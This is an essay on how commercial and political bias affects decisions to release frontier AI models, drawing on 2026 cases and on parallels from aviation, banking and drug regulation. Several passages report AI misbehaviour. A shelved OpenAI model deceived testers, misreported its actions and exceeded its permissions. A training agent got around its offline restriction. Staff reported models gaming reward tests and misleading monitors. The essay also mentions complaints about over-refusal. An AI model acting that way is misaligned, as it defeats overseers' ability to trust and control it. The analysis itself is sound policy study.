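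Rivals take the business that a cautious company turns down. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unconditional use of its software, and the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether the model was safe to release, but a company that delays a release can expect to lose customers in the same way.

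Commercial pressure can bias developers' judgements even if nobody lies. People whose shares and careers depend on a release may, without noticing, interpret vague words in a safety framework in favour of release. A small bias at each step, from choosing the tests to setting the threshold, could add up to a large one.

### A race between two companies

Competition can make two companies do something neither wants, as in this invented example. Two companies have equally good models ready. Each can release now or spend three months improving its safeguards. The market is worth $10 billion in profit, and they split it equally if they release at the same time. If only one releases now, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion.

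Releasing early also makes an accident more likely. Each early release costs each company an expected $1 billion, because a disaster would turn the public against both. The table shows what each company makes, in billions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 7 |
| A releases now | A 7, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B waits, A makes $7 billion by releasing now and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases now, A makes $3 billion by releasing now and $1 billion by waiting. A makes more by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release now and make $3 billion each, though they would have made $5 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

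The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each early release does $10 billion of such harm in expectation, which brings the total harm to $12 billion. A company gains $3 billion in sales by releasing now instead of waiting, whatever its rival does. It would therefore wait only if it had to bear more than $3 billion of the harm, which is a quarter of the total. In the example it bears $1 billion, or a twelfth.

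The result also depends on how many customers would switch. If the company that went first got only $5.5 billion of the market and the other got $4.5 billion, the extra sales from going first would be worth $0.5 billion. That is less than the $1 billion expected cost to the company itself, so both companies would wait.

Real developers release several models a year, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose both companies wait in each round, but if either releases early, both release early in every later round. A company that breaks this pattern gains $2 billion once but loses $2 billion in every later round. Waiting is then worthwhile if, after each round, there is at least a 50% chance of another.

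This could fail if executives believe that the next model will settle who leads the industry, because they would then care little about later rounds. It could also fail if companies can't check on each other. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

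Having more developers makes an early release more likely even if none of them is greedy. If five developers have similar dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release its model. The others then have to decide whether to keep waiting while a competitor takes their customers.

### Customers, staff and founders

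Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful, though mostly about harm to their own customers. A company that lets an AI agent work on its computer systems doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions or misreport what it did. That company gains little from a filter that stops a stranger making a pathogen, and is inconvenienced when the filter blocks its own work. In September Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos partly in response to complaints that the model refused too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer's bias is therefore probably small when it judges the risk of an unreliable coding agent, and much larger when it judges the risk of biological weapons.

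Employees can push for caution because the best researchers are hard to replace. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Resigning draws attention to a problem but leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee.

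Founders' convictions also affect how developers judge risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Amodei's work on AI's risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed, and argues that the size of those risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who believes this may accept real losses for safety. But a founder who thinks their own company is the most careful also has a reason to keep it ahead. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic commented after the White House accord on AI that "you can't do safety from second place". That may well be true, but every developer can use the same argument to justify moving faster.

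### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic made one of the most cautious release decisions so far when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give access only to selected partners, and only for cybersecurity work.

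Anthropic's safety framework did not require this. The *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not stem from the framework, and none of the framework's capability thresholds at the time covered hacking. Anthropic had also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. It gave up sales because its leaders judged that defenders should have the model first. This is good evidence that a developer can be more careful than its own rules require, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from those rules or held Anthropic to it.

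How much Anthropic gave up is unclear. Amodei has listed the delay among the company's costly safety decisions. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on the list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A shortage of computing power may have been one of them. When Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, the White House objected over both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. If computing power was that scarce, Anthropic may not have been able to serve the public anyway.

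The objection also shows that a developer can be more cautious than its commercial interests suggest and still be less cautious than the government. Anthropic thought 120 carefully chosen organisations were few enough, but officials, who had no formal process for reviewing models at the time, wanted fewer.

In a later post on expanding the programme, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 with its filters on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. Either Anthropic's engineers solved a hard problem quickly or the company accepted weaker safeguards than it had wanted in the spring. The public evidence is not enough to show which happened, and the June dispute with the government was largely about this question.

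Restricted access has since become a regular part of Anthropic's business. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, including access to Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This reduces the revenue Anthropic loses by being cautious, because it can sell a dangerous ability to vetted customers while withholding it from everyone else.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

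On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

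Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. But she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its actions. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits.

OpenAI announced the delay a day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to promote the model. But paying customers would have noticed the faults, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly favoured the delay. It also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were excellent for customers and dangerous only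 to other people.

Pauses in training are a better test of that, because customers don't see the problem that a pause is meant to fix. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got around the restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it added precautions. Bloomberg reports that it had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

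Anthropic also delayed training, but decided to do so later than OpenAI. In August, while OpenAI was slowing GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

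Both companies have also asked for common rules. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the most careful companies at a disadvantage. Either company in the two-company example would ask for the same thing, since neither can safely wait alone but both gain if both wait.

These cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are, because companies have good reason to announce that they are holding a model back but rarely publish the internal debate that led them to release a doubtful one.

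### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks also make allowances for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and determine that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

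A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding an ability from OpenAI's customers protects few people if attackers can already get it elsewhere. The danger is that each company will measure itself against the least careful one. No single release would then make things much worse, but once several companies had lowered their standards, attackers would have more models to choose from and more chances to find a weakness.

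Anthropic went further. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An appendix to the new policy, version 3.0, sets out what Anthropic would do instead in three situations:

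- If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

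The list does not commit Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor that takes weak precautions. Commercial pressure is strongest in this situation, shown in the right-hand column of the two-company table. The second commitment applies only if every competitor is careful. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

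Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the rewrite broke Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, which could well be right. But this defence also means the old promise was weakest when the public most needed it, since the company could withdraw it once keeping it looked expensive. A promise helps with the race only if breaking it costs a company more than the company gains by releasing early. In the two-company example, that gain is $2 billion.

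### Small breaches and unclear rules

Developers have a mixed record of keeping their remaining promises. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

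In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but it would also have been very convenient for a company under pressure to launch.

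Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model much more capable than its predecessors. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably a breach. It says a second possible breach is less clear, because a 30-day deadline for models in internal use begins only when Anthropic "determines" that a model qualifies, and the policy doesn't specify when it must decide. The post considers the lapse fairly unimportant except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

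Anthropic has also met some goals early. It had promised that by January 2027 it would build a way of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of offering rewards for attacks on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, though it had published the goal and the target date in advance.

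### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

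Because the scores measure what companies disclose, a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret gets no credit. Some secrecy is sensible, so the 17% probably understates how well companies protect their weights, though it accurately shows how little the public can check.

The latest known grades are narrower, covering only companies' published plans for containing a model that escapes control. Guidelight AI Standards, a group whose chief scientist, Steven Adler, used to work on safety at OpenAI, graded five companies. OpenAI did best, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, while Anthropic and Meta did worst, according to ZURB. The grades don't show whether a company keeps its promises.

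Companies also have a legal reason to avoid specific safety promises. A lawyer told TechCrunch that such a promise can become a deceptive marketing claim if the company breaks it, ZURB reports. Scoring companies against their own promises has a drawback, since the easiest way to get a perfect score is to promise nothing specific.

### Employees' doubts in November 2026

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees worried that models learn to cheat on the tests that reward them, and that the most advanced ones give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought these problems were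 fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The two dozen anonymous sources may not be representative, because people with worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their fear about profit is also a prediction about what executives will do, not a report of a release that executives had already forced through. Still, these employees know the models far better than outsiders do, and many presumably own shares that would gain value from a release. Their doubts are therefore more convincing than the same doubts from a competitor or a campaigner. They also show that people within a developer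 disagree, and the people who know a model best may not be the ones who decide what to do with it.

Before the market opened that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time. If the report caused the fall, investors may have been worried about accidents or about Anthropic becoming more careful. Only a worry about accidents would give executives a reason for caution.

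### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Companies in other industries have judged their own products for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes how commercial pressure distorted Boeing's judgements about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and it wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training for their pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary.

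The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the company did not tell the agency. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software in two of the aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

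In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did work delegated by the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Their expertise didn't help the FAA because Boeing never shared the most important result. A government that relies on a developer's own tests of an AI model faces the same danger. Requiring developers to hand over all serious adverse results, including those they consider misleading, would help more than asking for their conclusions.

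The case also weakens the hope that the prospect of losing money will make a company careful enough. The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, but its managers presumably never expected such a loss, and a large penalty does little to discourage people who are confident that nothing will go wrong. Investigators could also easily tell who had built the aircraft, whereas an AI developer has less to fear if they can't work out which model an attacker used.

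Aviation offers mixed evidence about delegation, however. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. The manufacturers worked to detailed standards, and investigators examined every serious crash and published the lessons. AI has few settled standards, so a developer's employees have more room to interpret a bad result favourably. The FAA also did poorly once it had its own evidence. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

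### Banks that model their own risk

Banks provide better statistical evidence, because they make thousands of risk estimates that researchers can later compare with actual outcomes. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Safer loans need less capital. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank can use standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, its own model of how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate of default risk lets the bank hold less capital, which is usually more profitable.

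Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened when Germany introduced these rules in 2007. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a single bank had some loans under its own model and others still under the standard weights. Many firms also borrowed from several banks. The researchers could therefore compare similar loans, often to the same firm, where the main difference was whether the bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

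The banks' models systematically underestimated risk. An earlier version of the study, from 2016, found that five to ten more loans in every 1,000 defaulted than the models predicted. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard weights, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. The underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain.

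This is close to what the theory of decision bias predicts, and the supervisors' approval of the models didn't prevent it. As with the interest rates, a regulator could check AI developers by comparing what a company reports about a model's danger with decisions in which the company has a reason to be accurate, such as how closely it monitors the model on its own computers. If a company reported that a model was poor at hacking but kept the model away from the company's source code, the regulator should ask why.

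The size of the banks' bias doesn't carry over to AI, and developers don't always underestimate risks. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest hacking rating even though that meant stronger safeguards. But if a developer did underestimate a catastrophic risk, nobody could find out the way the German researchers did. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its developer puts the chance at 0.1%. There would be a 74% chance of getting through 30 releases without a catastrophe, compared with 97% if the developer were right. A long run of safe releases would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer's estimates were honest.

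## How politics affects governments' judgements

Officials also have biases (*g* in the delegation theory), even though they don't earn money when a model is released. These biases have at least four possible sources.

| Source of bias | Likely effect | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favour or retaliation | Too lax with the government's friends, too strict with its critics | Officials treat companies with similar test results differently, or punish a company soon after it criticises them |
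| Regulatory capture, when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees | Too lax, or rules that only the largest companies can meet | Rules change to suit the companies, or unwelcome findings disappear |
| National rivalry | Too fast | Officials loosen a standard because another country is catching up, without new evidence about the model |
| Uneven blame for mistakes | Too strict | Standards tighten after a visible disaster but don't loosen when delay does harm |

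Opposite biases don't cancel out. Suppose a government is too strict by 0.2 with half the companies and too lax by 0.2 with the rest. Its average bias is zero, but the bias in each decision still adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected loss. That is twice the loss from imperfect knowledge in the earlier example.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-documented case of possible retaliation in 2026 began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the dispute was partly about the model's risk, and Anthropic was the more cautious side.

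On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. One of the two statutes he used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

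In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The legal test she applied would be useful for judging other government decisions about AI companies. Anthropic first had to show that its statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have.

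Lin relied partly on the timing of the punishment, which came the day after Amodei's statement, and on officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and in the four-page memo justifying the designation, officials complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Officials also didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. A few days before they called Anthropic a danger, they had threatened to declare it essential to national security. The memo's author, Emil Michael, told Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

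The evidence also went against the memo's technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the department is running it, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential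 contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority counted refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. It also notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

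On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

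The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, although the judges disagreed about motive. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, and the appeals court considered only Claude's exclusion from defence systems and contracts. A military that wants a model without restrictions has an ordinary reason not to buy Claude. That reason doesn't explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why a contractor could not do unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence of retaliation is strong for these wider measures but much weaker for the defence exclusion.

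Punishing a company for its restrictions could also make other developers less careful. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies cannot keep promises of safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. They argued that a genuine finding starts with a specific threat, considers the alternatives and records the reasons before anyone acts, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth, however, announced the designation four days before he formally made it.

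### The removal of CAISI's director

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The department did not give that reason. It had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

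If the Post is right, officials may have removed Burns over a conflict of interest, which would be a reasonable concern about someone who was going to test Anthropic's models. But they could have kept him away from those models, and his career was public knowledge when they chose him. Public evidence doesn't settle the motive, but hostility toward Anthropic is at least as plausible, since the removal came less than two months after the president called it a "radical left" company.

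The effect on CAISI is clearer. Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Dean Ball helped write the administration's AI strategy and later left the White House. In late June, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI. He presumably meant the people making the decisions, since CAISI's head of AI safety once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Ball added that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared, and could not talk to other agencies.

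Politics can therefore make a government less informed as well as more biased. In the earlier example, the government's expected loss was 0.03. If losing experts doubles its average squared error to 0.04 and political pressure doubles its bias to 0.2, its expected loss rises to 0.08. An unbiased government that knew nothing would have about the same expected loss, 0.083.

CAISI has since moved closer to the president. The administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the industry, while others thought that being nearer to Trump could bring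 it more attention and money. Both could happen. In June, the people running AI policy in the White House included Susie Wiles, the chief of staff and a political strategist who had not usually worked on AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A tester who reports to such people may find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result.

### Secret standards

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the government's unpublished testing framework. The companies under review have seen at least a draft of rules that the public can't read.

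This is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Governments normally consult the companies they regulate, and a captured regulator probably wouldn't have taken Anthropic's best models offline, as this government had two months earlier. The evidence would be stronger if the final text had changed to suit the companies, but outsiders can't compare it with the draft.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the summer that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Ball thought that the administration didn't know either, and that until it had a standard it would refuse every request to release a model this capable to the public. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 returned within days and GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

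Some secrecy is justified, because a developer could train its model to do well on a published hacking test, and the details might help attackers. These risks are a reason to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact thresholds, but not who decides, how long they have, or how a company can object.

Secrecy also hides the evidence of bias. To prove favouritism, an outsider would need to compare how officials treated two companies with similar scores. Some politicians seem to want more openness. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) argued in *CAISI Letter* that more research from CAISI would help American developers compete. By August members of Congress were asking why its public reports had stopped.

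### Rivalry with other countries

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the White House's AI czar in October. A month earlier, he had rejected calls for a pause because other countries are still developing AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That reason may be sound, since a pause that only let a less careful country take the lead might make everyone less safe. It becomes bias if officials want to be first for its own sake, or use rivals as a reason to ignore test results. The stated task of Clayton's new group is to keep America in the lead, which creates some pressure toward this bias. However, his predecessor, David Sacks, has supported the idea of a slowdown.

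Rivalry can also make a government stricter. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, it cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the model. So rivalry with China may lead officials to favour building models quickly but waiting longer to share them.

Sharing a model slowly with other countries can be a mistake even on security grounds. Capelouto (2026), in Semafor's *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*, quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who points out that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders". A British hospital may run the same software as an American one. If officials in Washington count only harm to Americans, they will undervalue letting the British hospital's engineers use the model to fix that software, and an attack that starts there may spread to the United States.

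### Objections to a government gatekeeper

The Cato Institute expects any agency that approves AI models to suffer from regulatory capture, political pressure and legal uncertainty. It thinks such an agency would punish companies the government dislikes, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order extra reviews of a medicine for political reasons. It considers the danger greater for AI because people use models to express opinions. It criticises the present voluntary scheme most harshly, calling it worse than formal licensing because companies can't appeal against unwritten rules.

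Cato argues that the suspension of Fable 5 shows that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. But Anthropic had let the government test its models, so its treatment is weak evidence of how the government would treat companies that refuse. It might even be evidence that cooperating doesn't protect a company. The designation better supports Cato's general worry, discussed in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

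Ball is more concerned about who gets to use the models. If the government allows only a few organisations to have the best ones, they will probably be organisations that are already powerful, including the government itself. This gives the government a conflict of interest, because it can keep using models that it denies to others. Ball also argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching many people use the models, so a long restriction may delay safety improvements.

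When Ball wrote this, he was about to join OpenAI, which gains from faster releases. But he calls the government's worries about frontier models legitimate, and he wants licensed private auditors rather than an unsupervised industry.

The usual reply is that these faults come from improvised government, and that a statute, published criteria and an independent agency would fix them. Cato accepts much of this and wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and requires officials to publish their reasons and hear appeals. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. So the two sides disagree less about whether the government should have a role than Cato's attack on an "FDA for AI" suggests.

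The Anthropic cases show that a statute helps only if it is specific. The law in Lin's case requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure would do. The government's records didn't show what other measures it had considered, so Lin could count that against the government. The appeals court applied a similar law to the same dispute but deferred to the department. Congress could make the law more specific. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July a defence bill contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

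Published criteria and secure jobs for experts would also make favouritism harder, but they would not stop an agency from being too cautious with every company. The FDA has a detailed statute, published standards and thousands of career scientists, so its record is a good test of how much bias remains despite such safeguards.

### How strict medicines regulation should be

Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to be too strict. An FDA official who approves a harmful drug may have to face injured patients and a congressional hearing, but usually nobody confronts an official who delays a good drug, because the patients who needed it never find out that it would have saved them.

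Congress tightened drug rules in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Congress also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline. Thalidomide had never gone on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held it back under the old law.

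In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether the law had benefited patients. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated from earlier trends that it would otherwise have stayed at around 40. He reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a useless drug once they have tried it, so he used sales to estimate how many useless drugs the law had kept out, and found very few. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved on bad ones, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

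Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed his method in 1975. The method's weak point is probably its assumption about doctors, who often can't tell whether a drug caused a patient's recovery. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had approved before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective, although many had sold for years.

The fall in new drugs also had other causes, since it began before the law passed and happened abroad too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly halved it. That effect is large, but much smaller than Peltzman's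 comparison suggests.

None of this proves that FDA officials were avoiding blame, since Congress set the new standard. The AIDS epidemic is better evidence. In the late 1980s, patients who were dying while they waited for new drugs protested outside the FDA. Now that the people harmed by delay could identify themselves, delay became embarrassing too, and the agency began to approve drugs for such patients faster.

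Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict approval should be for different diseases. By convention, a trial is designed so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The researchers looked for the percentage that would do least harm overall. A simplified version, with invented numbers, works like this:

1. A new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless and have side effects.
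2. A trial gives the drug a score. Useless drugs score 0 on average and working drugs score 2.8, but luck spreads the scores around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
3. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a cut-off. A higher cut-off keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more working ones.
4. Let *A* be the harm from approving a useless drug and *R* the harm from rejecting a working one. The expected harm is ½ × *A* × (the share of useless drugs that pass) + ½ × *R* × (the share of working drugs that fail). It is lowest when the cut-off is 1.4 + ln(*A*/*R*)/2.8, where ln is the natural logarithm.

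| Which mistake is worse | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug, by 10 times | 1.3% | 28% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |
| Rejecting a working drug, by 10 times | 28% | 1.3% |

In this example, the conventional 2.5% makes sense only if approving a useless drug is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a working one.

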